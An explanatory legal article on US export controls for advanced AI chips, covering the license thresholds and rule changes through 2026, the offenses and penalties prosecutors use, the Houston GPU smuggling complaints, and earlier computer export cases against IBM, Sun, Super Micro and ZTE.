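# Criminal prosecutions and civil penalties for AI chip export violations

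## What US law restricts and who enforces it

Since October 2022, the United States has required a license to send the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. Federal prosecutors have charged people with smuggling chips there without a license, and the Commerce Department can fine companies that break the same rules. These chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations in parallel and so suit training and running AI models. The GPUs that recur in the criminal cases are designed by Nvidia, an American company. They are shipped individually, on a baseboard (a circuit board that joins several GPUs, usually eight), or inside a finished server.

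A company in Texas may buy a server full of Nvidia GPUs from a local dealer without anybody's permission, because export law regulates where the server goes and who will use it. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) lets the President control the export of goods from the United States, their re-export from one foreign country to another, and their transfer within a foreign country. Under ECRA, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which specify which goods need a license for which destination, user and use. In *Criminal Complaint*, BIS special agent Fox (2025) sets out this framework for a Houston court before accusing Benlin Yuan, the president of an IT company in Virginia, of conspiring to violate it. A domestic purchase can still be part of a crime, because the federal smuggling statute also covers anyone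 who buys, receives or hides goods inside the United States knowing that they are to be exported illegally.

### The thresholds and the product codes

Sensitive products carry an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), a code based on their technical characteristics that determines which controls apply. The first chip rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), created code 3A090 for advanced chips and 4A090 for the computers, assemblies and components that contain them. Both codes took effect on October 21, 2022. BIS justified them by citing China's use of advanced computing to speed up military decisions, design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and surveil its citizens.

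In that first version, a chip needed a license if it could both exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and score at least 4800 on a measure of computing power. The score is the number of operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. For example, a chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 300 × 16 = 4800. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts.

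Because of its data-transfer condition, the first rule did not cover chips with high computing power but slower connections. According to Fox, Nvidia developed new GPUs specifically for China after that rule, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) widened the controls to cover them. The second rule, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), came out in October 2023 and took effect on November 17. It dropped the data-transfer condition and named the computing-power score "total processing performance." A data-center chip now fell into the top tier, 3A090.a, if it scored at least 4800, or if it scored at least 1600 and had a performance density of at least 5.92.

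Performance density is roughly the score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. At the threshold of 5.92, a chip that scores only 1600 still needs a license if its area is about 270 square millimeters or less. BIS added the density test because buyers could otherwise have matched the power of a restricted chip by combining a larger number of small ones. A lower tier, 3A090.b, covered weaker data-center chips, which exporters could send to China after notifying BIS and waiting 25 days for any objection. Exporters could not use that route for data-center chips in the top tier.

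In *Criminal Complaint*, BIS agent O'Neill (2025) accuses the New York businessman Fanyue Gong of conspiring to smuggle GPUs. O'Neill and Fox, also a BIS agent, both attribute the 4800-or-1600 test to the October 2022 rule, but it comes from the October 2023 rule. The error probably does no harm in their cases, since the conspiracy they describe began in November 2023 and involved products well known to be restricted. For a borderline chip shipped in the spring of 2023, however, the choice of test could determine whether the exporter needed a license.

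The two affidavits give the same classifications for the products in the Houston investigation:

| Product | ECCN | What the code covers |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 GPU (80 GB) | 3A090.a | The chip itself |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 GPUs; A100 and H200 baseboards | 4A090.a | Computers, assemblies and components that contain such chips |
| Super Micro servers with A100 baseboards | 5A002.z | Products with encryption functions that also meet the chip thresholds |

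All three codes lead to the same license requirement for China, which for this purpose includes Hong Kong.

One commenter told BIS that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the 2022 rule. BIS disagreed, though it simplified the calculation in 2023. The complaint is somewhat valid for a company with thousands of product lines, but much less so for a person who deals in H100s and H200s, which are among the best-known restricted goods.

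### One server from factory to port

The first step is to classify the product. If Super Micro, a Californian server maker, builds a server around a baseboard of eight A100s, its classification is 5A002.z. The Bureau of Industry and Security introduced the ".z" endings in 2023 so that exporters and officials could tell AI hardware from ordinary equipment with the same number. Building the server in Asia would not necessarily take it out of American jurisdiction, because the EAR's foreign direct product rules can require a license for goods made abroad if they derive from certain American technology or software.

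A dealer then sells the server to a firm in Houston. This sale needs no license, but the dealer has reason to ask about the end user, the person or company that will run the server, because the Houston firm may be a straw purchaser hiding the real customer.

To ship the server to Shenzhen, the firm must apply to BIS for a license. BIS decides with input from other federal agencies and can attach conditions to its approval. Until January 2026, it reviewed applications for such servers under a presumption of denial, so applicants could expect a refusal.

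The 2023 rule extended the license requirement beyond China to other countries that raise concerns about national security or missile proliferation or that are under a US arms embargo. Fox treats Taiwan and Thailand as destinations that needed no license, but that holds only if the declared destination and customer are real. Since November 17, 2023, an exporter has needed a license for almost any country if it knows that the server is going to a company that is headquartered in China or has a parent headquartered there. BIS wanted to stop Chinese firms from setting up data centers abroad to train models on chips they could not import. If a server goes to Thailand and somebody later sends it on to Hong Kong, the second leg is a re-export and needs a license just as a direct shipment would. Transshipment, the routing of goods through an intermediate country, therefore makes the violation harder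 to detect but does not make it lawful. Fox alleges that GPUs worth at least $60 million, bought by one Houston company, reached China and Hong Kong by routes that included Singapore and Malaysia.

At the port, the exporter or its freight agent files Electronic Export Information, a declaration to the US government of what is leaving and where it is going. They must file it for goods worth $2,500 or more, and for goods of any value that need a license. For a server like this one, the 2023 rule also requires ".z" at the very start of the goods description and requires the seller to print the ECCN on the invoice. A truthful declaration for Shenzhen would therefore show the government that a restricted server was on its way to China. In the Houston investigation, both agents allege that the paperwork described GPUs as "adapters," "adapter modules" or "contactor controllers." Knowingly filing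 false export information is itself a federal crime, whatever happens to the goods afterward.

### Rule changes in 2025 and 2026

The 2023 thresholds are still in place, but the list of destinations and the chance of getting a license have changed, so the legality of each shipment depends on the rules in force when it was shipped.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule had also moved part of the license requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies abroad into a different section of the regulations, and *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026) reports that exporters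 were unsure whether the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had suspended that part too. The bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated May 31, confirmed that the requirement had remained in effect since November 2023. An exporter who sold to a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia, for example, during the year of uncertainty might plausibly plead confusion, but an exporter who shipped to Shenzhen could not, because the rules on exports to China itself were unaffected.

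In December 2025, the administration decided to allow some sales of the H200 to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security made the decision law through its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force from January 15, 2026. The rule kept the license requirement but replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. This class includes the H200 and less powerful chips already on sale in the United States.

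The conditions are strict. The exporter must certify that

- American customers will face no delay in their own orders,
- production for China will not take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve American users,
- shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what US customers have received,
- the recipient will screen its customers and block unauthorized remote access, and
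- an independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States has tested the chips there before export.

BIS expected about 100 additional applications a year. The new policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. Re-exports from a third country and sales to Chinese-headquartered companies elsewhere are still subject to the presumption of denial. Shipping an H200 to Shenzhen through Kuala Lumpur without a license was illegal in February 2026, as it had been a year earlier. The policy change did not retroactively authorize chips that smugglers had already shipped, however a jury might view it.

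The third change directly affects the transit countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force from November 19, 2026, requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk in these countries of diversion, in which goods go to a user or country other than the declared one. Buyers with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The rule also requires a license for chips that the exporter knows will go into a data center supplying Chinese-headquartered companies with large amounts of computing power. Morrison Foerster puts the cutoff for a large amount at 12 million units of total processing performance, which equals 2,500 chips that just reach the 4800 threshold. The rule formally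 rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule. Its text uses "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" because a presidential order changed the official term.

In smuggling cases, the five-country requirement matters most. Under the earlier rules, an exporter could ship servers from Los Angeles to Singapore with papers that looked entirely proper. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that prosecutors in one California case acknowledged that exports to Malaysia and Singapore needed no license at the time. They therefore had to show what the exporter knew about the real customer or the onward journey, and much of that evidence is overseas. Since November 19, the first leg of such a trip has itself been a violation unless the exporter has a license or an exemption applies. The change does not apply to earlier shipments.

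### Investigators, prosecutors and regulators

BIS writes export rules, decides on licenses, and enforces the rules through special agents in its Office of Export Enforcement. Some of these agents previously worked elsewhere in law enforcement. Fox investigated drug trafficking, and O'Neill came from the Air Force's investigative service. BIS agents can also detain goods. In May 2025 they detained a shipment of GPUs at a New Jersey warehouse and sent a formal notice to a man who said he was the owner's lawyer.

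They can usually get help from other agencies. Homeland Security Investigations, the main investigative arm of the Department of Homeland Security, pursues smuggling. Customs and Border Protection, also part of the department, runs the system that receives export declarations. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) contributes experience in counterintelligence and financial crime. All three investigative agencies are working on the Houston network, and their responsibilities overlap a good deal.

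Only the Justice Department can prosecute these cases, and it does so mostly through the US attorney's office in each federal district. An agent may start a case by swearing to a complaint before a magistrate judge, as Fox and O'Neill did. But a complaint has to show only probable cause, and both agents state that theirs leave out much of what investigators know. Their accounts are allegations until a defendant admits them or a court finds them proved.

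To convict someone under ECRA, the government must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that they acted willfully, meaning they knew their conduct was unlawful. A conviction can bring prison, a fine, and forfeiture of goods or money tied to the crime. BIS imposes civil penalties itself through administrative proceedings, where it generally need not prove willfulness. It can fine a company or bar it from exporting, but it cannot imprison anyone. If a shipping clerk misreads the product codes and sends a server to Shenzhen without a license, the employer may owe a civil penalty even though nobody committed a crime. If the clerk knew the rule and falsely declared the server as "adapters", the Justice Department can prosecute, and BIS can still pursue the company for the same shipment.

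## Choosing the charges

An illegal chip shipment usually breaks several federal laws, because the people behind it have also lied on an export form, moved money and agreed on a plan. Prosecutors choose which of these laws to charge under, and that choice determines what they must prove about the defendant's state of mind and the maximum sentence a judge can impose. The maximums below apply to one count against an individual.

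| Offense | Mental state | Maximum prison term | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating ECRA (50 U.S.C. 4819) | Willfully | 20 years | $1 million |
| Smuggling from the United States (18 U.S.C. 554) | Fraudulently or knowingly | 10 years | $250,000 |
| Conspiracy (18 U.S.C. 371) | Intent to commit the planned crime or to defraud the government | 5 years | $250,000 |
| False export information (13 U.S.C. 305) | Knowingly | 5 years | $10,000 |
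| Money laundering (18 U.S.C. 1956) | Intent to promote a listed crime, or knowledge that a transaction hides criminal proceeds | 20 years | $500,000 or twice the sum involved |
| False statements (18 U.S.C. 1001) | Knowingly and willfully | 5 years | $250,000 |
| Wire fraud (18 U.S.C. 1343) | Intent to defraud | 20 years | $250,000 |

The $250,000 figures come from the general federal fine statute, which also lets a court impose a higher fine of up to twice the gain or loss from the crime. That alternative applies to ECRA too, so the fine can exceed $1 million in a case involving tens of millions of dollars. PolicyRisk's *Penalties for Unlawful Export Information Activities*, a copy of section 305 current to September 2026, shows that Congress exempted the false export information offense from the general fine statute and capped its fine at $10,000 per violation.

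### What each offense covers

The U.S. Code's *Penalties*, the section that enforces ECRA, makes it a crime to willfully violate the act, the EAR or a license. For an unlicensed chip shipment, prosecutors must prove that the EAR covered the item, that its destination or end user required a license, that nobody had obtained one, and that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. The section lists ten kinds of unlawful act, some of which don't involve exporting. It bars anyone from buying, storing, transporting or financing goods, or negotiating to do so, knowing that a violation has happened or is about to happen. A warehouse owner who knowingly stores smuggled servers, or a lender who knowingly pays for them, therefore risks the same 20 years in prison as the exporter. The act also applies to foreigners when they handle goods under US jurisdiction, which matters when the buyers and organizers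 are in Shenzhen or Hong Kong.

The smuggling offense, in the U.S. Code's *Smuggling goods from the United States*, is broader in that it covers exports "contrary to any law or regulation of the United States." A charge can therefore rest on violations such as a missing license or a false export declaration. Like ECRA, the offense also covers people who knowingly handle the goods before they leave the country.

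The smuggling statute does not contain the word "willfully," but this probably helps the government less than it seems to, because a person who hides servers knowing that their export would be illegal already has most of the knowledge that a prosecutor would have to prove under ECRA. The statute's main advantage is that prosecutors can choose which law to allege the export broke.

Conspiracy under section 371 requires an agreement between at least two people and an act by one of them to carry it out. According to the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, the maximum is five years even when the planned crime carries much more, and lower if that crime is a misdemeanor. ECRA has its own ban on conspiracy, with a 20-year maximum and no mention of an act beyond the agreement. Section 371 is still useful in two ways. A single count can cover a plan to break several laws, such as a plan to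 smuggle goods and file false declarations. It also punishes conspiracies to defraud the United States, and the Supreme Court held in *Haas v. Henkel* that this includes obstructing the lawful functions of a government department. The government need not lose any money. A group that gives BIS false information to keep it from making a licensing decision fits that description fairly well.

Giving false export information is the narrowest offense and often the simplest to prove. A person commits it by knowingly failing to file Electronic Export Information, knowingly filing something false or misleading, or using the filing system to further any illegal activity. Prosecutors do not have to show that the goods needed a license. The Code of Federal Regulations' *False or fraudulent reporting on or misuse of the Automated Export System* (2018) extends the offense to exporters, their agents and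 carriers, and to information submitted "directly or indirectly." A smuggler who gives a freight agent a false description can therefore be guilty even though the agent filed it. An agent who believed the description has committed no crime.

Prosecutors can use money laundering charges to reach the financing. Some versions of the offense cover the proceeds of crime. They apply when a defendant moves money that they know comes from a felony, even if they don't know which one, either to promote further crime or to hide the money's origin. Another version covers money sent across the US border to promote a listed crime, even if the money was legally obtained. *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Texas, describes allegations that the Houston businessman Alan Hsu and his company received more than $50 million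 from China to fund GPU purchases. Such money is not proceeds, because the smuggling has not yet happened, but sending it to promote the smuggling can still be laundering.

The U.S. Code's list of crimes that can support a laundering charge does not name ECRA. It includes smuggling under section 554, but for export violations it still cites the Export Administration Act of 1979, which Congress repealed in 2018. An editorial note points readers to ECRA's penalty section, but the note is not law, and a defense lawyer could argue that an ECRA violation does not count. Prosecutors can avoid the dispute by basing the laundering charge on smuggling. They can also use a companion offense, section 1957, against anyone who knowingly deposits or spends more than $10,000 in proceeds, as the Congressional Research Service's *Money Laundering* (2026) explains. Section 1957 does not require intent to hide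 the money or promote a crime, but it depends on the same list.

Lies to officials can bring charges under section 1001, the general false-statements law. The lie must be material, meaning capable of influencing a government decision, but the speaker need not be under oath. ECRA separately forbids false statements to any US agency in an export investigation or in connection with an export, including statements passed on through another person. The same lie to a BIS agent can bring up to five years in prison under section 1001 or up to 20 under ECRA. ECRA also treats statements to Commerce about a license or other authorization as remaining in effect, so an exporter who learns that a customer's plans have changed must tell the department in writing.

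Wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property by deception, using an interstate or international electronic communication. Lying to BIS to get a license is hard to charge as wire fraud because the Supreme Court held in *Cleveland v. United States* (2000) that a license is not property while the government still holds it. Lying to a server dealer about the end user is easier to charge, even if the dealer received the full price, because the Court held in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) that deception to induce a sale can be fraud without intent to cause a financial loss. The seller is therefore a potential victim, which helps prosecutors when a manufacturer would have refused the order had it known the real customer.

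### Four theories of how the law was broken

The simplest theory is an unlicensed export directly to China or Hong Kong. Most of the proof comes from records: the product's classification, the air waybill, and a search of BIS's files for a license. The paperwork may still be false. Fox describes a bill of lading from March 2025 that openly named the Hong Kong logistics company as the recipient but called the goods "adapter groups." Agents believe the goods were GPUs, but they inferred this from similar shipments and did not open the boxes in this one.

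If exports to the declared destination need no license, prosecutors must prove that the exporter knew the goods would go on to China. The EAR treat an export that passes through one country on its way to another as an export to the final destination. An exporter who knows the servers are going to China therefore breaks the law when they leave Los Angeles, even if they never get beyond Malaysia. An exporter who learns this only after delivery has not committed the same violation, but may commit another by helping to send the servers on.

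Prosecutors used this theory in a California case from October 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) reports the indictment of Greg Lui, the owner of a technology company, for allegedly using false paperwork and shipments through third countries to send servers to China. The first of the three counts, which remain unproven, is conspiracy to violate ECRA.

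Prosecutors can charge a customer who deceives an innocent exporter. Suppose a trading company in Kuala Lumpur signs a false statement that it will run the servers itself, and an American manufacturer believes it and ships them. The manufacturer has not acted willfully. The trading company has exported nothing from the United States, but it has caused the illegal export, and ECRA makes causing a violation an offense. Prosecutors can use the same theory against someone in China who gives false descriptions to an American freight agent, though getting that person into an American courtroom is much harder than drafting the charge.

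Prosecutors can also bring charges if the goods never leave the country. ECRA sets the same 20-year maximum for attempts and conspiracies as for completed exports, so agents can seize a shipment without weakening the case that follows. The smuggling statute also covers attempts, and it bans buying or hiding goods before export, so a person can commit the full offense inside a New Jersey warehouse. Charging that offense avoids a possible argument about whether sticking labels on boxes was close enough to exporting them to count as an attempt.

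### One pallet under three laws

On June 10, 2025, BIS agents opened a pallet of 26 boxes and found 85 Nvidia A100 GPUs worth about $663,000. According to Fox, the labels described them as "contactor controllers" made in Taiwan, and the shipping papers listed Taipei as the destination. Suppose prosecutors charge the person who organized the relabeling and booked the flight.

Under ECRA, prosecutors would have to prove that the chips needed a license for their real destination and that the organizer knew the shipment was unlawful. Showing that the chips were controlled would be fairly easy, since the A100 is classified under 3A090.a. Showing that they needed a license for their destination would be harder, because exports to Taiwan did not normally require one. Prosecutors would need evidence that the GPUs were going on to China or that the Taiwanese recipient had a Chinese parent company.

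Fox has substantial circumstantial evidence on this point. An employee of a Shenzhen company allegedly gave instructions for removing the Nvidia labels. An earlier packing slip for the same GPUs listed a German recipient and a Colorado address that also appeared on shipments sent to Hong Kong through Canada. If a jury found that China was the destination and that the organizer acted willfully, the organizer would face up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million or twice the gain.

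A smuggling charge would require proof that the organizer tried to export the GPUs illegally, or hid or moved them knowing they were meant for illegal export. The route to China would establish that the export was illegal, but so could a plan to export the GPUs under a false declaration. Prosecutors could therefore have a case even if the jury was unsure where the GPUs would end up. The maximum sentence would be 10 years in prison and a fine of $250,000 or twice the gain.

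To convict the organizer of filing false export information, prosecutors would need to prove only that the declaration was false and that the organizer knew it. It would not matter whether an A100 needs a license or where the pallet was going. The maximum penalty would be five years in prison and a $10,000 fine for each false filing. But section 305 does not ban attempts. If agents had stopped the pallet before anyone filed the declaration, the offense would not have been completed, and prosecutors would have to charge an agreement to file it as a conspiracy under section 371.

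A conviction on all three counts would allow up to 35 years in prison if the judge ordered the terms to run one after another. Federal sentencing guidelines usually group counts that arise from the same conduct, so adding up the maximums is a poor way to predict the sentence. The extra counts are more useful as a fallback, because a jury that doubts the China connection can acquit on the ECRA count and still convict on the others.

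Prosecutors could also try to bring the false description itself under ECRA, as a false statement made to effect an export. That would restore the 20-year maximum without proof that the chips were going to China. They would still have to prove willfulness, and a jury might find 20 years' exposure for a wrong label excessive if it was not convinced about the destination. (Juries do not normally learn the maximum sentence, but defense lawyers and judges certainly know it.)

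### Why two Houston defendants faced different charges

Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong allegedly served the same Hong Kong logistics company, and agents filed complaints against them four days apart. One agent accused Yuan of conspiring to violate ECRA, while another cited sections 371 and 554 against Gong. The U.S. Attorney's Office listed maximum sentences of 20 years for Yuan and 10 for Gong. Gong's maximum must come from section 554, the smuggling statute, because conspiracy under section 371 carries at most five years.

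Neither complaint explains the difference, but their wording offers a clue. Long passages are nearly identical, except that Fox writes of the "unlicensed export" of GPUs where O'Neill writes only of their "export," and Fox describes violations of "U.S. export laws" where O'Neill has "U.S. export and other laws." Fox also alleges that Yuan acted "knowingly and willfully" and states that neither Yuan nor the known co-conspirators had a license. O'Neill makes neither allegation about Gong. The changes are consistent enough to look deliberate, and they suit a smuggling charge that could rest on false paperwork as well as on a missing license.

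The evidence about each man's knowledge probably mattered too. Yuan allegedly agreed that his inspectors would not mention China, and he belonged to a group chat where a colleague posted a document with the question of whether their planned cover story would violate the EAR. The document is unusually direct evidence that the participants had the regulations in mind, although it dates from after BIS had detained the goods. The evidence against Gong mostly concerns hiring people to cover Nvidia labels. One of these workers told agents that Gong never disclosed the purpose. Videos about export restrictions made the worker suspect something was wrong, but that suspicion does not prove what Gong knew.

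Seniority in the scheme is a weaker explanation. Hsu pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export activities and admitted a role in exports or attempted exports worth at least $160 million, yet the U.S. Attorney's Office put his maximum sentence at 10 years, half of Yuan's. A plea agreement may account for the lower maximum, since prosecutors often accept a lesser charge to secure a conviction without trial.

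The government's changed position on the H200 is unlikely to have influenced the two complaints. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) notes that President Trump signaled looser controls on that chip the same day the Justice Department announced the case. That was December 8, six days after O'Neill swore out the complaint against Gong. A complaint is also only the opening charge, and prosecutors can add or replace counts when they seek a grand jury indictment. The difference between the two complaints is a better guide to the evidence available in late 2025 than to how either man's case had to end.

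### Civil penalties and denial orders

BIS can impose penalties over the same shipment without a prosecutor and generally without proving willfulness, though some violations require proof of knowledge. To penalize a warehouse for storing goods in connection with an illegal export, for instance, BIS must show that the warehouse knew about the violation. Before imposing a penalty, BIS must give notice and an opportunity for a hearing before an administrative law judge. At the hearing, it has to prove only that the violation more likely than not occurred.

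The maximum fine for each violation is a fixed sum or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is larger. The statute sets the fixed sum at $300,000, and the government generally adjusts it for inflation every year, as the University of Rochester's *Violations / Penalties* explains. The January 2025 adjustment raised it to $374,474. Twice the value is therefore the larger amount for any transaction worth more than about $187,000. At the prices in Fox's affidavit, which work out to $7,800 per GPU, roughly two dozen A100s would be worth that much.

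For the pallet of 85, the civil maximum would be 2 × $663,000 = $1,326,000, which is more than the $1 million criminal fine under ECRA. BIS can also find several violations in one shipment, such as an unlicensed export and a false statement, and each has its own maximum. The agency may consider the seriousness of the conduct and the company's culpability and cooperation. *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that penalties are rising and that pending bills could raise fines further.

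For many trading companies, a denial order, which takes away the right to export, is a greater threat than a fine. BIS can impose one as a civil penalty, alone or together with a fine. Standard denial orders also forbid other companies to supply the denied person with goods covered by the EAR or to help export them. A large manufacturer might survive a fine of twice the transaction's value, but a small reseller of GPU servers under a denial order would have very little to sell because it could not buy American chips. Anyone who knowingly ignores a denial order risks prosecution under ECRA.

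BIS can also deny export privileges on the basis of a criminal conviction, for up to 10 years from the date of conviction. After notice and an opportunity for a hearing, it can extend the denial to related people and companies, which stops an owner from moving the business to a sister company. Qualifying convictions include those under ECRA and sections 371, 554 and 1001, but section 305 and the money-laundering statute are not on the U.S. Code's list. A defendant who negotiates a plea only to a false filing under section 305 would therefore avoid this automatic ground for denial, and BIS would have to bring a civil case or use some other power to impose the same ban.

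When BIS believes that a violation is imminent, it can issue a temporary denial order before any conviction or civil finding. These orders last up to 180 days at first, and BIS can renew them. BIS can issue an order without warning the company, since a smuggler who was warned could move the goods. If BIS is wrong, a legitimate exporter may lose months of trade before it can clear its name.

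## Chip and computer export prosecutions before 2023

Federal prosecutors brought cases over smuggled chips and computers decades before the first AI chip rule. Most of the tricks alleged in the Houston investigation, such as false labels and invented customers, also appear in those older cases. The legal basis for the older cases was different, because for most of the period between 1994 and 2018 the EAR rested on a presidential declaration of emergency.

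### From a lapsed act to ECRA

Congress passed its first comprehensive peacetime export controls in 1949, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021). That law and its successors had expiry dates, and the last of these laws, the Export Administration Act of 1979, lapsed more than once. One lapse lasted from August 1994 until Congress revived the act in November 2000, according to a charging letter from the Bureau of Export Administration (2001), as BIS was then called. The act expired for good in August 2001.

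During each lapse, the President kept the EAR in effect under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which allows restrictions on foreign trade during a declared national emergency. Willfully violating the EAR during those periods was a crime under IEEPA, and the indictments from those years cite it.

Defendants argued that a president could not use emergency powers to run a permanent licensing system. Yi-Chi Shih, an engineering professor whom a jury convicted of exporting chips to China, made this argument to a federal appeals court. In *United States v. Shih*, Hurwitz (2023) rejected it for the court, partly because judges hesitate to second-guess a declared emergency and partly because the same court had upheld a similar arrangement in 1982. Shih also argued that IEEPA gave the President too much of Congress's power to define crimes. Hurwitz answered that the statute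 requires the President to consult and report to Congress, and that it does not punish people who break the rules unwittingly.

The low civil penalties were a bigger practical weakness. BIS could fine a company $10,000 per violation, or $11,000 for violations after October 23, 1996. It was still using the $11,000 figure in 2006, a small fraction of today's maximum.

ECRA repealed most of the 1979 act in August 2018 and has no expiry date. A transition section carried over the existing rules, orders and licenses, so exporters faced much the same regulations as before. A defendant charged under ECRA can no longer argue that the emergency was a pretext.

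### Companies that sold computers

In February 1996 IBM applied for a license to sell a computer to Arzamas-16, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. The computer would ship from Germany, so IBM also needed permission from the German government, which refused in May. That same month IBM's Russian subsidiary began separate talks with an affiliate of the laboratory's purchasing agent. USIS's *IBM Unit Fined $8.5 Million for Computer Exports to Russia* (1998), which reprints the Justice Department's announcement, reports that the subsidiary then sold the affiliate 16 computers for about $1.5 million, knowing they were going to the laboratory. It shipped them through a freight company in the Netherlands without applying for an American license. Within weeks the Commerce Department told IBM that it would not approve the original application. In November a subsidiary employee helped install the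 16 computers at the laboratory, and the affiliate ordered a seventeenth for about $600,000.

The subsidiary pleaded guilty in 1998 to 17 counts under IEEPA and the EAR. Court papers showed that the Moscow office had told headquarters the computers were for oil field research (Miller 1998, Washington Post). The court imposed the maximum fine of $8.5 million, about four times the price of the computers, and the Commerce Department added $171,000 in civil penalties. Russia declined to return the computers.

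Silicon Graphics, a California computer maker, sold four systems to another Russian weapons laboratory in 1996. The sale became public when Russia's atomic energy minister announced that his ministry had bought American supercomputers, according to testimony in the Wisconsin Project's *Selling US Supercomputers*. The company said in 1997 that it had understood the computers were for environmental research. In 2003 it pleaded guilty to two felonies and agreed to pay a $1 million fine and $182,000 in civil penalties, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced.

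The closest early precedent for the AI server cases is probably that of a single server that Sun Microsystems exported to a reseller in Hong Kong in February 1997. US investigators later found it at the Changsha Institute of Science and Technology, a Chinese military institute also known as the National University of Defense Technology. The Bureau of Export Administration alleged that a Sun subsidiary in Hong Kong had caused a false statement to be made to investigators that the customer was "China Scientific Inst." and the server's purpose was "city electricity."

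BIS dealt with Sun through civil penalties. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Sun Microsystems, Inc. Settles Charges over Unlicensed Exports* (2003), the parent company and two subsidiaries agreed to pay $291,000, a small sum for a large computer company, to settle 24 charges. The charges also covered a sale to the Egyptian army and an altered end-user certificate that Sun had submitted in response to a subpoena. The reseller paid $22,000. Each Hong Kong subsidiary paid $11,000, the maximum for one violation, for its part in the China sale. The subsidiary accused of making the "city electricity" statement neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

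Super Micro, whose servers appear repeatedly in the AI chip cases, has an earlier conviction. Between September 2001 and March 2003, it sent servers, motherboards and computer cases to Iran through the United Arab Emirates six times, according to the *Proposed Charging Letter* from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS also alleged that the company or its freight agent declared three times that the goods needed no license.

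The criminal case was narrower, covering 300 motherboards worth about $27,600 in total that Super Micro sold to a company in Dubai, according to IT World Canada's report on the plea agreement. Super Micro pleaded guilty in 2006 to one count under IEEPA and paid a $150,000 fine. It also paid $179,327 to the Treasury Department and $125,400 to BIS, 95 percent of the $132,000 maximum for the 12 violations BIS charged.

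Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China*, quotes a sentencing memo that called the fines "sufficient to deter other companies from committing similar crimes." She pairs this with the March 2026 indictment of a Super Micro co-founder and two others, who allegedly sent servers to China through a Southeast Asian company. The methods are similar, but that is weak evidence about deterrence because the new charges are unproven, prosecutors have not accused the company, and neither case named the co-founder until 2026.

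Fines became much larger with ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications equipment maker. Between 2010 and 2016, ZTE shipped about $32 million of American goods to Iran without licenses, according to the Department of Justice's *ZTE Corporation Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay Over $430.4 Million*. Its managers planned to use "isolation companies" to buy the restricted parts and keep ZTE's name off the transactions. Workers packed the American parts among ZTE's own products and left the American parts off the customs declarations.

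ZTE stopped new shipments of American equipment after Reuters exposed the trade in 2012, then resumed them during the investigation. Its lawyers, who did not know this, assured the government that the business had ended. About 13 employees removed records of the new sales from company databases, and ZTE set their email accounts to delete messages every night. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate IEEPA, obstructing justice and making a false statement. It agreed to pay $892 million to three government departments, about 28 times the value of the goods, and another $300 million if it broke its agreement with BIS. ZTE's lies are probably a large part of why the multiple was so high. IBM's subsidiary, which cooperated, paid about four times the value of its sales in the 1990s, although maximum penalties were lower then.

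### Individuals who bought military chips

Most of the people who went to prison were trying to get specialized components. In 2015 Jiang Yan, a parts dealer from Shenzhen, tried to buy programmable chips made by the American company Xilinx. The chips tolerate radiation, which makes them useful in satellites and missiles. Yan wanted 22 of them at $37,000 each, Evertiq reported, and the supplier he approached was an undercover agent.

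The agent told Yan that the chips needed an export license and would have to be stolen from military stock. Yan offered counterfeits to replace them, and an associate, Daofu Zhang, mailed eight from China. Yan, Zhang and a third dealer, Xianfeng Zuo, then flew to the United States to complete the purchase, and agents arrested them at the meeting point in Connecticut. The Department of Justice's *Citizen of China Who Attempted Illegal Export of Advanced Military Computer Chips* reports that Yan pleaded guilty to attempted unlicensed export and to conspiring to traffic in counterfeit goods. Zuo pleaded guilty to the counterfeiting conspiracy, according to The Register's *Chinese chap in the clink for trying to swap US Navy FPGAs* (2016).

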